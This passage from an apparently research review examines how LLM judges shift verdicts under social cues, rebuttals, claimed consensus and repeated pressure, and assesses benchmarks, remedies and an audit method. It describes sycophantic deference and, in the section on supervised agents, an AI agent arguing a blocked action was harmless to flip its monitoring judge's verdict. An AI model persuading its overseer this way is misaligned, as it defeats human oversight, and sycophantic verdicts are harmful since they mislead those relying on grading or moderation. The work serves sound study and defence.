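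### Rebuttals, appeals and supervised agents

Scientific peer review already has a formal stage at which the judged party answers back. Authors receive the referees' criticisms and write a rebuttal, after which the referees may revise their scores. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, had Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 referee 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. They then answered the criticisms with a confident rebuttal that contained no new evidence. On a ten-point scale, the average score rose by 0.42 with Gemini and 0.65 with GPT. No score fell. (The share of papers that gained is 81% in the text and 89% in a caption.)

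A rise of half a point could decide a borderline paper. But the experiment had no neutral second request and no rebuttal with real evidence, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the confident tone, or whether a good rebuttal would have raised the score more.

In *ReviewerToo*, Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025) tested whether a rebuttal improves the decision. The open model gpt-oss-120b reviewed 1,963 submissions to the same conference in several roles, and a language model wrote the rebuttals. In the role of a theorist, the reviewer's macro-F1 score against the conference's real decisions fell from 71.9 to 63.6 when a rebuttal was added, and it also did worse in two other roles. The paper's error rates don't fit its accuracies as printed, but they do fit if the columns show rates of correct decisions instead. On that reading, the theorist recognised 68% of the rejected papers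 before the rebuttal and 45% after it, while recognising more of the accepted ones, so the rebuttal again lowered the threshold for acceptance and also made the theorist somewhat worse at telling the two groups apart.

Human referees also respond to other opinions. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) studied more than 4,000 reviews for a language-technology conference and found that conformity with the other referees explained revised scores better than the quality of the authors' reply did. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) also found that the other referees' scores strongly predicted changes, which were concentrated on borderline papers. This resembles the effect of the three invented reviewers, although the other referees in these studies were real and had read the paper.

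In moderation, only the losing side would appeal, a complication that none of these experiments includes. Suppose a judge labels 100 posts as toxic, 80 of them correctly, every poster appeals, and the judge reverses itself 30% of the time whether or not it was right. It restores 24 toxic posts and 6 harmless ones. Nobody appeals when the judge wrongly passes a toxic post, so those errors remain. An appeal with a good argument should sometimes succeed, but the judge would have to tell good arguments from bad ones much better than GPT-4o did.

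The same problem could arise when a judge supervises an AI agent that can reply, for instance by arguing that a blocked action was harmless. The agent and the judge might be the same model. In *Jagged Judges*, Claude 4.6 Opus as the persuader changed 70% of verdicts when the judge was another copy of itself and 47% when it was another company's model. Grok-4.1 Reasoning showed the reverse, changing 19% of verdicts against itself and 36% against other companies' models, so sharing a model with the judge is not always an advantage.

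## Why verdicts shift, and whether sycophancy is the right name

The table compares the main experiments, which differ in the cues they changed, the role they gave the model and the generation of model they used. It leaves out the debate studies because none of them isolated a social cue.

| Study | Cue | Where it sits | Model's role | Effect | Models from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbani and colleagues, question sets | A speaker gives the answer | Graded text | Outside judge | Says "correct" from 4 points less often to 15 points more, by model | 2024–25 |
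| Rabbani and colleagues, quarrels | The poster makes the claim | Graded text | Outside judge | Says "correct" 16 to 44 points more often | 2024–25 |
| Farzi and colleagues | "Me" replaces the attacker's username | Transcript and answer options | Outside judge | Blame on the attacker falls by 8 to 10 points on average | 2024–25 |
| Lee and colleagues | A hedge in a right answer | Wording of the answer | Outside judge | Acceptance changes by −47 to +2 points, by model | 2023–24 |
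| Lukassen and colleagues | A claimed majority for the worse answer | Attached note | Outside judge | 1 to 6 extra changes per 100 verdicts | 2026 |
| Germani and Spitale | An author from China | Attached note | Outside rater | Agreement on politics falls by 3 to 24 points | 2024–25 |
| Kim and Khashabi | A counterargument comes from the user | Next message | Defends its own answer | Adopts the rival answer 12.5 points more often than when judging | 2024–25 |
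| Dutta and Moharir | A challenge | Message after the verdict | Judge under challenge | 49% of verdicts change, against none after a neutral request | 2024 |
| *Jagged Judges* | A first challenge | Message after the verdict | Judge under challenge | 14% to 32% of yes-or-no verdicts change | 2025–26 |

Effects tend to be larger when the question is a matter of opinion or the evidence is thin. Calling the attacker "Me" changed whom the judges blamed but hardly changed whether they detected an attack. Blame shifted more when the judges could not read the attack. In *Jagged Judges*, nearly every kind of pressure had its largest effect on verdicts about whether a text was AI-written, which a judge has to infer from style. There are exceptions. For example, Gemma's largest shift on the nine question sets came in mathematics.

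Models also differ a great deal. Rabbani and colleagues counted the items on which a judge assessed the statement correctly but the speaker incorrectly. At least one of the four judges made this error on 49.4% of the 3,244 items, but all four made it on only 61, of which 43 were Reddit quarrels. Given each judge's error rate, chance alone would have produced about 4 shared items, so some material is risky for every judge. Most of the items that produced errors did so only for particular models.

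All four judges agreed more with speakers on everyday advice. In science and mathematics, GPT-4o agreed with speakers much less, while Gemma and Qwen agreed with them more. A reluctance to disagree can't explain GPT-4o's results in those subjects.

### The judges' stated reasons

Rabbani and colleagues looked for causes in the short explanations that came with the verdicts. They read more than 300 flips to list the types of failure, then had GPT-4o mini choose the main type for each of 2,414 flips. The table gives the six most common types, in percent.

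| Main type of failure | Deference flips | Sceptical flips |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherence, such as noting a flaw and accepting the claim anyway | 29.7 | 41.0 |
| Social framing: validating feelings instead of checking the claim | 26.9 | 7.8 |
| Contradicting a fact | 18.7 | 32.6 |
| Accepting the claim because a speaker made it | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Applying a different standard of quality | 7.6 | 4.0 |
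| Dropping an earlier uncertainty | 6.6 | 12.4 |

They conclude that deference comes from social accommodation and scepticism from breakdowns of logic. But GPT-4o mini, the coder, was also one of the four judges, so it may share the habits it was classifying. The prompt also asked for the chosen answer before the reasoning, so judges that followed this order explained their verdicts only after giving them.

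The coding covered only verdicts that changed from right to wrong, which makes bad reasoning look more typical of the changes than it was. On the graduate science questions, GPT-4o judged the statement correctly but the speaker incorrectly 46 times. Its accuracy figures imply another 39 changes from wrong to right, which the coding left out.

The contrast in social framing may come mostly from the Reddit quarrels. The quarrels supplied 505 of the 1,911 deference flips (26%) and 55 of the 554 sceptical ones (10%) in the paper's full count, close to the 26.9% and 7.8% in the table. If judges talked about feelings mainly in the quarrels, where the question was ambiguous, the contrast is weak evidence of how they treat speakers elsewhere.

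The coding is no clearer about charitable reading, the idea that judges accept loose claims in speech that they would reject in a definition. The list had a code for filling gaps in what a speaker said, and GPT-4o mini never chose it as the main reason. Yet several examples under other codes look like charity. One judge rejected the statement that chameleons change colour to camouflage themselves, because camouflage is only one reason, but accepted the claim from a speaker as "one of the primary reasons". The coder filed this under incoherence. GPT-4o mini also accepted the statement that humans have 24 ribs but rejected the same answer from a speaker, because the phrasing "could imply a misunderstanding". Charity probably explains some of the deference on loosely worded answers, but it can't explain why a judge would reject a speaker's answer that it accepted as a statement.

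### Reluctance to contradict people

Rabbani and colleagues prefer another explanation, that training on human preferences has made models treat disagreement with a person as something to avoid. GPT-4o mini's lower agreement with a speaker labelled "LLM" fits this explanation, but the reversed quarrels do not, because the judges readily contradicted Speaker 1, who was human, as was the poster.

Preference training also seems unnecessary for the basic effect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions preceded by a user's wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time on average, and every model did so at least 46.6% of the time. Three of the seven, OPT, Falcon and Pythia, lack the "Instruct" label that the other four carry, so they had probably received no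 preference training. But weak models may simply repeat a letter they have just read, which would produce agreement without any social cause. A cleaner test would compare the same model's verdicts as a judge before and after preference training.

Wang and colleagues also compared a user's own belief with a belief attributed to a third person ("they believe"). All seven models agreed more with the first-person version, by 13.6% on average. That difference is small compared with the overall agreement rate, so the models probably still followed many opinions attributed to people outside the conversation. This matters for third-party judgment because all the opinions being judged are someone else's.

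Wang and colleagues studied how the shift arises inside Llama 3.1 8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. They used the logit lens, which estimates the answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. The estimates with and without the user's opinion were similar for the first ten layers and then diverged, with the user's answer becoming dominant at about layer 19. First-person opinions changed the last layers more than third-person ones did.

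The researchers then copied the model's internal state at layer 32 from a run without the opinion into a run with it, and agreement with the user dropped by 36%. They take this as proof that late layers cause sycophancy, but the measurements show when the preference appears and don't establish why. Layer 32 is the last layer, where the answer is almost settled, so copying its state comes close to replacing one answer with another. One would also expect larger changes in the last layers if first-person opinions change more answers.

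Farzi and colleagues cite this work to support their finding that judges are lenient toward "Me", but the two situations differ. In Wang and colleagues' prompts, "I" comes with an answer that the model can adopt, whereas "Me" is only the name of one speaker in a transcript.

### One view from three sources

If models yield to please users, a view should sway them most when it comes from the user. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sycophancy* by having eight models answer 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They recorded each model's own answer, then presented a position it had not favoured as the previous answer of the model itself, the user or another AI. They counted the model as committed if it then gave this position a higher probability than its original answer. These are the commitment rates, in percent, for the three models the paper groups as older.

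| Model | Attributed to the model itself | To the user | To another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 44 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80 | 61 | 49 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100 | 100 | 61 |

All three models gave more weight to a view attributed to the user than to one attributed to another AI, which agrees with the drop that Rabbani and colleagues found for the label "LLM". But GPT-4o and DeepSeek gave the most weight to a view presented as their own. As with the self-attributed arguments in Nikeghbal and colleagues' study, consistency with a stated record explains this better than a tendency to please the user.

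Small changes in wording strongly affected GPT-4o's results. In a smaller test, it committed in 80.6% of cases after "Note that your previous answer was", 24.2% without "Note that", 13.3% without "your" and 10.8% without either. Wang and Koch attribute the effect to the word "your". The pooled results support this, but GPT-4o's rate was high only when the prompt included both parts. It may have treated the full phrase as an instruction to stay consistent.

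In the other five models, the gap between self and user was at most 28 points, and the gap between self and another AI ranged from 5 to 27. The paper presents this as progress in newer models. That grouping is odd, because it counts Phi-4 as newer even though Phi-4 came out in December 2024, well before DeepSeek-V3.2. The dilemmas have no right answers, so the study can show how much weight models give to a source but not whether this made them less accurate.

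### Stories that favour the narrator

Farzi and colleagues suggest that models learn from their training text to side with narrators. In collections of quarrels from Reddit, readers blame the narrator less often than the other people in the story, so a model could learn to associate the first person with being in the right.

*BayesBench* offers some evidence for this. A separate judge checked whether the models' sympathetic replies to posters went beyond the facts revealed so far. Samanta and colleagues report rates of unwarranted support of 72% for defensive posters, 60% for neutral ones and 56% for those who blamed themselves. Most of the unwarranted support therefore occurred even when posters did not plead their case, though the models may have supported the poster because the poster was their user.

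The "Me" experiment is a better test, because a judge with this habit should avoid blaming "Me" whether or not "Me" is guilty. Farzi and colleagues' conversations have 3.1 speakers on average, so about 2.1 of them are innocent. When Llama 3.1 8B read a visible attack under real usernames, it failed to blame the attacker in 37.6% of its verdicts. If all of those verdicts blamed somebody else, it blamed each innocent speaker about 18% of the time. It blamed the same innocent speakers only 9.9% of the time when they were labeled "Me". The table repeats this calculation for all four judges, in percent.

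| Judge | Innocent speaker blamed under a username (estimate) | Innocent speaker blamed as "Me" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17 | 10.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 19 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11 | 13.8 |

Llama and Qwen avoided blaming "Me" in both situations. Mistral and GPT-4.1 mini blamed an innocent "Me" slightly more often than the same person under a username. All four must have been trained on many first-person stories, so that training alone does not explain why only two of them avoided blaming "Me".

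### Weak conviction

The best evidence suggests that uncertain verdicts are more likely to change. *Jagged Judges* compared three possible predictors, all measured before any challenge, and found that agreement among the nine judges was the best. The more of them agreed on an item, the less often its verdicts changed under pressure. The correlation averaged 0.59 in magnitude and had the expected sign in all 84 combinations of task and pressure. The corresponding figures were 0.42 for a judge's own consistency on repetition and 0.37 for its consistency when the order of two arguments changed.

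This fits the earlier findings that cues mostly change close calls. Wang and Koch saw a similar contrast when they argued for positions at various distances from a model's own. Their arguments moved every model on the moral dilemmas but did not move Qwen-3.7-Max on 17 factual items, for which they had kept only confident initial answers.

Uncertainty explains which verdicts shift but not the direction, since GPT-4o and Gemma shifted in opposite directions on graduate science. Something else must make a judge lean one way, and it seems to vary by model and subject. That lean can change more verdicts when the judge is less certain of them.

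### When an objection is evidence

A judge should sometimes change its verdict in response to an assertion or an objection, because both carry information. People often assert things because they know them, and they object to wrong rulings more often than to right ones.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. It must keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality it is judging, and change it when an edit alters that quality. A judge that never changed its verdict would meet the first condition and fail the second. The seven judges tested scored 0.945 on the first condition, stability, but only 0.319 on the second, responsiveness, and they largely missed edits that made a claim more definite. By this standard, a judge is right to react to some hedges and assurances, because they change what the answer claims.

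For an objection, Bayes' rule gives the size of the proper response. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of its verdict, so the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. Suppose also that an objection is twice as likely if the verdict is wrong as if it is right. This factor of 2 is the likelihood ratio. After the objection the odds are 4 to 2, and the judge's confidence should be

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 2) = 67%.

A judge that is 80% sure of its verdict, or 4 to 1, should become less sure when it sees evidence against that verdict, but it should change the verdict only if the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 4. The threshold is 1.5 for a judge that is 60% sure and 19 for one that is 95% sure. Many flips on borderline items could therefore be reasonable, and *Jagged Judges* deliberately selected such items.

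A denial without reasons is weak evidence that a verdict is wrong. *Jagged Judges* challenged every verdict, right or wrong, so a challenge there had a true likelihood ratio of 1. The judge was not given this information, but there is little reason to assume a high ratio in ordinary use either. If 90% of people object when a moderator wrongly removes their post, and 60% object when the removal was right, the ratio is 1.5. An objection would then lower the judge's confidence in a removal from 80% to 73%. Yet GPT-4o mini withdrew nine in ten of its acceptances of true statements after a single unexplained denial. That would be justified only if nearly all of those verdicts had been close calls.

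Treating repetition as evidence is even harder to defend, because the same person's doubt gives the judge almost no new information the second time. Yet in *Jagged Judges*, ten expressions of mild doubt changed nearly twice as many yes-or-no verdicts as one did, and most of the increase had occurred by the second message.

Claimed expertise should carry more weight than an anonymous opinion if the judge believes the claim. Some discount is sensible because anyone can claim expertise, but a judge that used assertions as evidence would still give less weight to a self-declared beginner than to a professor. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the user's stated level of expertise changed agreement by no more than 4.4 points in any model. In *Jagged Judges*, an argument from a claimed specialist had little more effect than an anonymous one. The models seem to respond to an opinion without much regard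 for how reliable its source is. Dutta and Moharir's older judges are an exception, because claimed experts moved them most.

Several objectors can justify a change of verdict when one would not. Three independent reviewers who object, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 8, which would lower a judge's confidence in its verdict from 80% to 33%. Real reviewers share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten LLM judges, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent ones. With the same correlation, three reviewers are worth about 2.1, and their combined ratio is roughly 4.3, just enough to reverse the verdict. The judges that gave way to an invented consensus may therefore have responded sensibly to false evidence, which is gullibility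 and needn't involve any wish to please.

The label "Me" could also be evidence. If the people who submit quarrels are usually the injured party, as in the Reddit set, a speaker labelled "Me" is slightly less likely to have started the fight. This should affect the verdict when the judge cannot see the attack, but hardly at all when it can read who wrote the insult. Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern when it had to identify the attacker, so a reasonable guess about narrators does not explain its behaviour.

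Most of these experiments record the judge's verdicts but not its confidence, so it is hard to say whether a particular flip was justified. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier research on how models weigh new information, some of which recorded only one judgment instead of one before the information and one after. Kumaran and colleagues did compare the model's confidence before and after it received advice.

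### Where the name fits

Strictly, sycophancy means siding with a person at the expense of accuracy, giving their word more weight than it deserves as evidence. Verdicts that change after bare denials and repeated doubt come closest to this definition. So does Kim and Khashabi's finding that a flat assertion from the user persuades models far more often than a tentative question, although neither gives a reason. Even in these cases, it is not certain that sycophancy is the right name, because some of Dutta and Moharir's judges abandoned an answer just after a message had endorsed it, which a tendency to please would not easily explain.

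The speaker labels on the question sets had a more general effect. They changed how readily the judge says yes, with little change in how well it tells true claims from false ones. "Dialogic deference" describes this well when the judge becomes more lenient, but not for GPT-4o in science and mathematics, where the same cue made the judge stricter. The penalty for hedged answers is also mostly a shift of this kind, with the judge becoming stricter.

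Other results fit neither description. The judges of the Reddit quarrels probably answered a different question from the one the experimenters meant to ask, and so did the models that marked down a Chinese author for holding an unexpected opinion. The penalties for invented citations and emotional rewrites may reflect the quality of the text. A model that adopts a view because it supposedly held that view before is being consistent. It is unclear whether Llama and Qwen were lenient towards "Me" because of favouritism or an awkward answer format, since both would produce the same data.

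Researchers now use "sycophancy" for so many behaviours that calling a model sycophantic is little help in predicting what it will do. Wang and Koch, citing a survey of experts by Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), describe sycophancy as a family of loosely related behaviours and note that training a model out of one form does not remove the others. A low sycophancy score on a test where a user states an opinion is therefore weak evidence about how the same model will judge two strangers.

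## Which uses are exposed, and what reduces the effect

The harm a social cue does depends on whether it accompanies everything the judge reads or only one side. Suppose a judge marks answers out of ten with a pass mark of 7, and a speaker's name adds 1.2 points to any answer it appears with.

| Where the cue appears | Answer A | Answer B | Answers that pass | Winner of a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
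| Nowhere | 6.5 | 6.0 | Neither | A |
| On both answers | 7.7 | 7.2 | Both | A |
| On B only | 6.5 | 7.2 | B | B |

If both answers contain the cue, the extra points cancel out in the comparison, but both answers pass when they should fail. If only B, the weaker answer, contains the cue, it wins the comparison and is the only one to pass.

A uniform rise in agreement therefore distorts pass-or-fail grading and moderation. The risk is greatest when an operator validates the judge in one format and uses it in another, for instance by setting the pass mark with bare statements and then grading chat transcripts. If the judge returns scores, the operator can correct a uniform shift by resetting the pass mark with transcripts, but a judge that returns only labels has no pass mark to adjust.

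Benchmarks that show two answers in the same layout are partly protected from bias, but differences in wording can still affect the verdict. One model may hedge more than another, and Lee and colleagues found that hedges alone can reverse a ranking. Training a model on the judge's verdicts can then make a cue that was rare at first more common. In disputes, the judge usually sees a one-sided account because one party writes and submits it.

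Cancellation also requires the cue to help good and bad answers equally, which isn't always the case. When Rabbani and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B questions about social stereotypes, adding a speaker raised its acceptance of right answers from 64.3% to 73.3% and of wrong ones from 13.3% to 44.3%. The gap between the two rates shrank from 51 points to 29. A comparison based on the same assessments would probably become less accurate too, even with a speaker for both answers.

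### Sycophancy benchmarks that rely on a judge

Conversations in sycophancy benchmarks are often too varied for a simple program to score, so researchers use a language model to judge whether another model gave in to the user. If social pressure in a transcript can also bias the judge, it can distort the measurement of sycophancy.

Hong and Byun used GPT-4o to judge 17 models in their benchmark, SYCON-Bench. In each five-turn conversation, a user disagreed with a stance that the model had to defend, justified a stereotype, or insisted on a false belief. The main score is the average number of turns for which the model resisted the user. The researchers checked GPT-4o's verdicts against human ones on 100 conversations of each kind, all with DeepSeek-V3 as the tested model.

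| Scenario | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 98.4% | 0.917 |
| Stereotypes | 86.4% | 0.690 |
| False presuppositions | 81.0% | 0.631 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the debates, the reported figures imply a chance agreement of about 81%, because most verdicts were the same. The kappa of 0.917 is therefore more informative than the raw agreement of 98.4%.

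However, the debate check shows little about judging under pressure, because GPT-4o saw only the assigned stance and the model's reply, not the user's objections. Other benchmarks could use the same design wherever the reply makes sense on its own.

Hong and Byun attribute the lower agreement in the other scenarios to indirect replies, such as soft corrections. They don't report whether the judge was too strict or too lenient, which matters because scoring stops at the first failure. If a model corrected the false belief every time but the judge wrongly failed 10% of its replies, the model would appear to give way in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of conversations and score about 3.7 instead of 5. The highest score in that scenario was 3.21, for DeepSeek-R1.

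The benchmark in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) exposes its judge to much more pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 played a user discussing 38 contested claims with an assistant in Brazilian Portuguese. After five turns, the judge, Qwen3.5-397B, read the whole transcript and decided whether the assistant's last reply agreed with the claim, disagreed, stayed neutral or refused. It had to cite words from the reply as evidence. An assistant counted as sycophantic on a topic if it agreed with both a user who supported the claim and one who opposed it. The median rate of sycophancy across 13 assistants was 50.0% when the user asked for an opinion and 78.9% when the user argued without asking.

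The judge may have contributed to that increase. Assistants rarely state an opinion when nobody asks for one, so the judge had to decide whether a reply amounted to a concession just after reading five turns of the user's arguments. The judge, Qwen3.5-397B, was also one of the 13 assistants, and it rated itself as mirroring the arguing user on 92.1% of topics. But it rated Claude Haiku 4.5 as sycophantic on only 7.9% of topics, so it did not classify every reply as agreement.

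Quoted evidence helps a person check individual verdicts. A more direct test would be to hide the user's messages from the judge, show it the same final replies, and count the verdicts that change. *Jagged Judges* may have the same problem, because it used GPT-5 to record whether other judges had changed their verdicts, and GPT-5 itself changed its verdicts most often under sustained pressure.

### Four remedies on one small judge

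Rabbani and colleagues tried four remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, the judge with the highest average DDS. DDS is twice the rise in how often a judge says yes when a speaker makes the claim. One remedy was an honesty instruction, in which they told the judge to think independently, ignore opinions in the conversation and trust its own knowledge. Another was relabelling, in which they changed the speakers' names to "AI Agent 1" and "AI Agent 2" and told the judge that no humans were involved.

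The other remedies retrained the judge on dialogues built from every question set except TruthfulQA. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to produce the right verdict for each dialogue. Direct preference optimisation used pairs of right and wrong verdicts to train it to make the right one more probable relative to the wrong one. The table gives averages over test questions from all nine sets.

| Remedy | Right about correct speakers | Right about incorrect speakers | Average accuracy | DDS | Says yes |
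|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 49.9% | 60.3% | +29.9 | 60% |
| Honesty instruction | 57.5% | 62.4% | 60.0% | +4.4 | 48% |
| Speakers relabelled as AI | 64.3% | 53.7% | 59.0% | +19.8 | 55% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81.5% | 80.9% | 81.2% | +9.7 | 50% |
| Preference optimisation | 84.7% | 70.1% | 77.4% | +23.8 | 57% |

The paper's main text reports that the honesty instruction reduced DDS from 33.8 to 10.4. Those averages include the Reddit quarrels, although the column heading mentions only the nine sets. The same mismatch inflates the reported effect of supervised fine-tuning. The main text gives an accuracy gain of 22.0 points and a DDS reduction of 24.1, but comparing the same nine sets before and after fine-tuning gives 20.9 and 20.2.

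The honesty instruction made the judge accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, so accuracy did not improve. It could still help an operator who grades statements and transcripts together and wants comparable pass rates. However, the researchers applied every remedy only to the speaker version and compared the results with the original judge's verdicts on statements. If the instruction also made the judge stricter about statements, part of the gap would return.

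Relabelling had less effect. It also gives the judge false information whenever the speakers are people, and it may work by biasing the judge against the answer.

### Over-correction into scepticism

On some subjects, the remedies pushed the DDS below zero, which Rabbani and colleagues describe as over-correcting from deference into scepticism. This happened on three sets with the honesty instruction, three with supervised fine-tuning, and one each with relabelling and preference optimisation.

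Some of this over-correction comes from the way they calculated the score. The DDS after training still uses the untrained judge's verdicts on statements as its baseline. On HaluEval, a set of fabricated answers, the untrained judge accepted 70.3% of true statements and 50.7% of false ones. A perfect judge of speakers would accept 100% of correct speakers and no incorrect ones, so its DDS would be

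(100 − 70.3) + (0 − 50.7) = −21.0.

This perfect judge would count as over-corrected under the paper's definition. The fine-tuned judge correctly judged 98.7% of correct speakers and 97.0% of incorrect ones, and its DDS was −19.3. Its DDS had the opposite sign on SocialIQA, at +61.0, even though it was about equally accurate on correct speakers (88.3%) and incorrect ones (87.7%). The untrained judge had rejected most true statements on that dataset.

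On a balanced set, the share of yes verdicts is a better check, because a judge that favours neither answer would return yes about half the time. The fine-tuned judge returned yes 51% of the time on HaluEval and on the mathematics questions, two of the three sets where it had supposedly become sceptical. On PlausibleQA, the third, it returned yes 45% of the time, a mild lean towards no.

The honesty instruction over-corrected on medical questions. The judge was already strict on these, giving speakers a yes verdict 41% of the time, and the instruction lowered this to 32%. With the instruction, it accepted only 46.7% of the right answers, compared with 52.5% when it judged them as bare statements. An instruction that makes a judge stricter on all questions will do harm on those where it was already strict enough.

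### Training that failed on the quarrels

The paper's training examples contain only dialogues, without the matching statements, so the two training methods rewarded correct verdicts on speakers. They did not directly reward consistent judgments across framings, although the paper describes them as doing so.

It is also unclear what the judge learned. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy on unseen HaluEval questions from 57.7% to 97.8%, but a small model is unlikely to have picked up the missing facts from other questions. In the paper's HaluEval example, the right answer is a bare year and the wrong one is a whole sentence, so the judge may have learned what fabricated answers look like. Whatever it learned carried over to TruthfulQA, where its accuracy rose from 67.3% to 93.4%. GPT-4o reached only 87.2% on the same speaker items, which makes it more likely that the judge learned some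 kind of shortcut.

The training failed on the Reddit quarrels. After supervised fine-tuning, the judge accepted 88.2% of the sentences labelled correct and 88.2% of those labelled incorrect, so it must have accepted both contradictory sentences in at least 76% of the quarrels. Its DDS rose from 68.6 to 134.6, and preference optimisation raised it to 137.9.

Rabbani and colleagues conclude that real quarrels need their own training data. The two-line dialogues in the training set were very different from chats of about 12 turns. But this difference in format can't be the whole explanation, because the training also had little success with short exchanges about everyday advice, where the share of yes verdicts stayed at 57% after supervised fine-tuning and rose to 68% after preference optimisation. Judgments without a checkable answer may be harder to correct with this kind of training.

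The prompts did not solve the problem either. On the quarrels, the honesty instruction lowered the DDS only from 68.6 to 65.0, and relabelling lowered it to 56.4. If the judge interpreted the question as being about who was in the right, telling it to be honest would not change that.

### Neutral labels and other perspectives

Removing a label that identifies someone as the narrator is an easy precaution, and Farzi and colleagues' results with "Me" support it. The choice of neutral label made little difference with GPT-4o mini. Changing the labels does not remove a slant in the background story, such as the one in the Reddit quarrels.

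A related approach is to tell the model to reason as somebody outside the conversation. In Hong and Byun's debates, Qwen2.5-7B held its stance for 4.02 of the five turns when told to reason as a person called Andrew, compared with 1.32 when told not to be sycophantic. GPT-4o held its stance for nearly all five turns with either prompt. Neither prompt had a clear effect in tests with false presuppositions. These models were assistants defending a position against a user. A judge is already outside the conversation, so the approach may help it less.

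An operator could also have the model judge each case from every party's perspective and accept only a verdict that stays the same. Rabbani and colleagues reversed the roles in the quarrels they tested, and Farzi and colleagues gave the label "Me" to different speakers in turn. Both did this to measure bias, and neither tested whether keeping only the stable verdicts would improve accuracy. People would also have to decide many cases themselves, including every quarrel in which a judge agreed with two contradictory sentences.

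### A fresh session for appeals

Someone who wants to appeal could also have the case reopened in a new session. The judge would read the original material, the reasons for the ruling and the objection together, without a user pressing it to change its ruling. Kim and Khashabi's experiment offers some support for this, since comparing two answers side by side worked better for correcting errors, though accuracy was only slightly higher.

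However, a fresh session may also make the judge more likely to give in to a weak objection, because it can no longer see its earlier verdict. Models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment tended to keep choices they could see. *Jagged Judges* tests objections only within one continuing conversation, so the effect of a new session on appeals is still unknown.

Existing data better support allowing only one message per appeal. The adaptive persuader in that study changed far more verdicts with ten messages than with one. This limit would not stop a good manipulator, but it would prevent them from adjusting the argument over several messages.

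### Agreement among several judges

An operator can also look for fragile verdicts before any challenge by running each item through several models and counting how many support the majority verdict. With the nine judges in *Jagged Judges*, a 9 to 0 split suggests a stable verdict, and a 5 to 4 split suggests one that pressure could change. This count was the best of the three predictors in the study and worked about equally well for every kind of pressure.

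The correlation between the size of the majority and how often verdicts changed varied by task. It was −0.86 for toxicity scores after arguments from a claimed expert, but only −0.01 for scores of political hedging under the adaptive persuader. The same nine models supplied both the majority and the verdicts that later changed, so an operator cannot assume that a panel will predict the behaviour of a judge outside it. The study did not test a smaller panel as a predictor. An operator with only one model can repeat the prompt, but this gives a weaker signal.

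When a large majority of a panel agrees, the verdict is stable but can still be wrong. All four judges tested by Rabbani and colleagues agreed more with speakers on everyday advice, so a vote among them would have kept the bias. Panel agreement is therefore best used to decide which cases a person should review.

### Auditing a judge

The experiments on social cues used datasets and prompts that researchers assembled, not records from a live grading or moderation service. Their rates may not apply to a particular system, so its operator needs to measure the effect on the system's own material.

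Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) offer a good model for such an audit in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* They gave safety judges a written policy and records of what AI agents had done, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Before attributing a changed verdict to the wording, they ran the original prompt three times and measured how often pairs of identical runs disagreed. They treated a change as practically important if it exceeded this noise floor by more than 5 percentage points.

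Switching to an equivalent policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the noise floor. Weng and colleagues used human labels to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones, and found that 18% to 43% of all observed changes came from equivalent rewrites of clear cases. A judge that ignored the policy would look stable under equivalent policies, so as a control they replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. This changed 32% to 71% of them, almost all in the expected direction.

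The same procedure can test a social cue:

1. Collect a few hundred items from real use, half of which the judge should accept. Have people label them without seeing the cue, and mark the items on which they disagree.
2. Make two versions of each item that differ only in the cue. Keep the question to the judge the same.
3. Run both versions three times and measure the noise floor of each.
4. Count the verdicts that change in each direction, and report clear and disputed items separately.
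5. Add some items with an edit that should change the verdict, such as a corrected fact, and check that it does.

Three hundred items gave Weng and colleagues an estimated chance above 85% of detecting a 5-point excess. For a worked example, suppose an operator tests 400 items, half of them correct claims, with and without a speaker. When the speaker is present, 60 verdicts change to "correct" and 24 change away from it. The other 316 stay the same, and McNemar's test ignores them. Its statistic is

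(60 − 24)² / (60 + 24) = 1,296 / 84 = 15.4.

If the speaker had no effect on how likely the judge is to answer yes, the two kinds of change would be about equally common. The statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of tests and reach 15.4 in fewer than 1 in 10,000.

A large enough sample can make a trivial shift statistically significant, so the size of the effect has to be calculated separately. Here the judge answers "correct" on 36 more items out of 400, a rise of 9 points. Since half the claims are true, the DDS is 18. With 300 true claims and 100 false ones, the same counts would not determine the score, which would be 12 if the whole net change fell on true claims and 36 if it all fell on false ones.

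Random changes make a real shift harder to detect, but they don't create one. Suppose repeating the prompt changes 30 verdicts by chance, 15 in each direction. Removing those would leave 45 changes towards "correct" and 9 away from it. The difference would still be 36, but the statistic would rise to 1,296 / 54 = 24. The test can also miss a large effect. If 42 verdicts changed in each direction, the statistic would be 0 even though more than a fifth of the verdicts depended on the cue. Comparing the total number of changes with the noise floor would reveal this.

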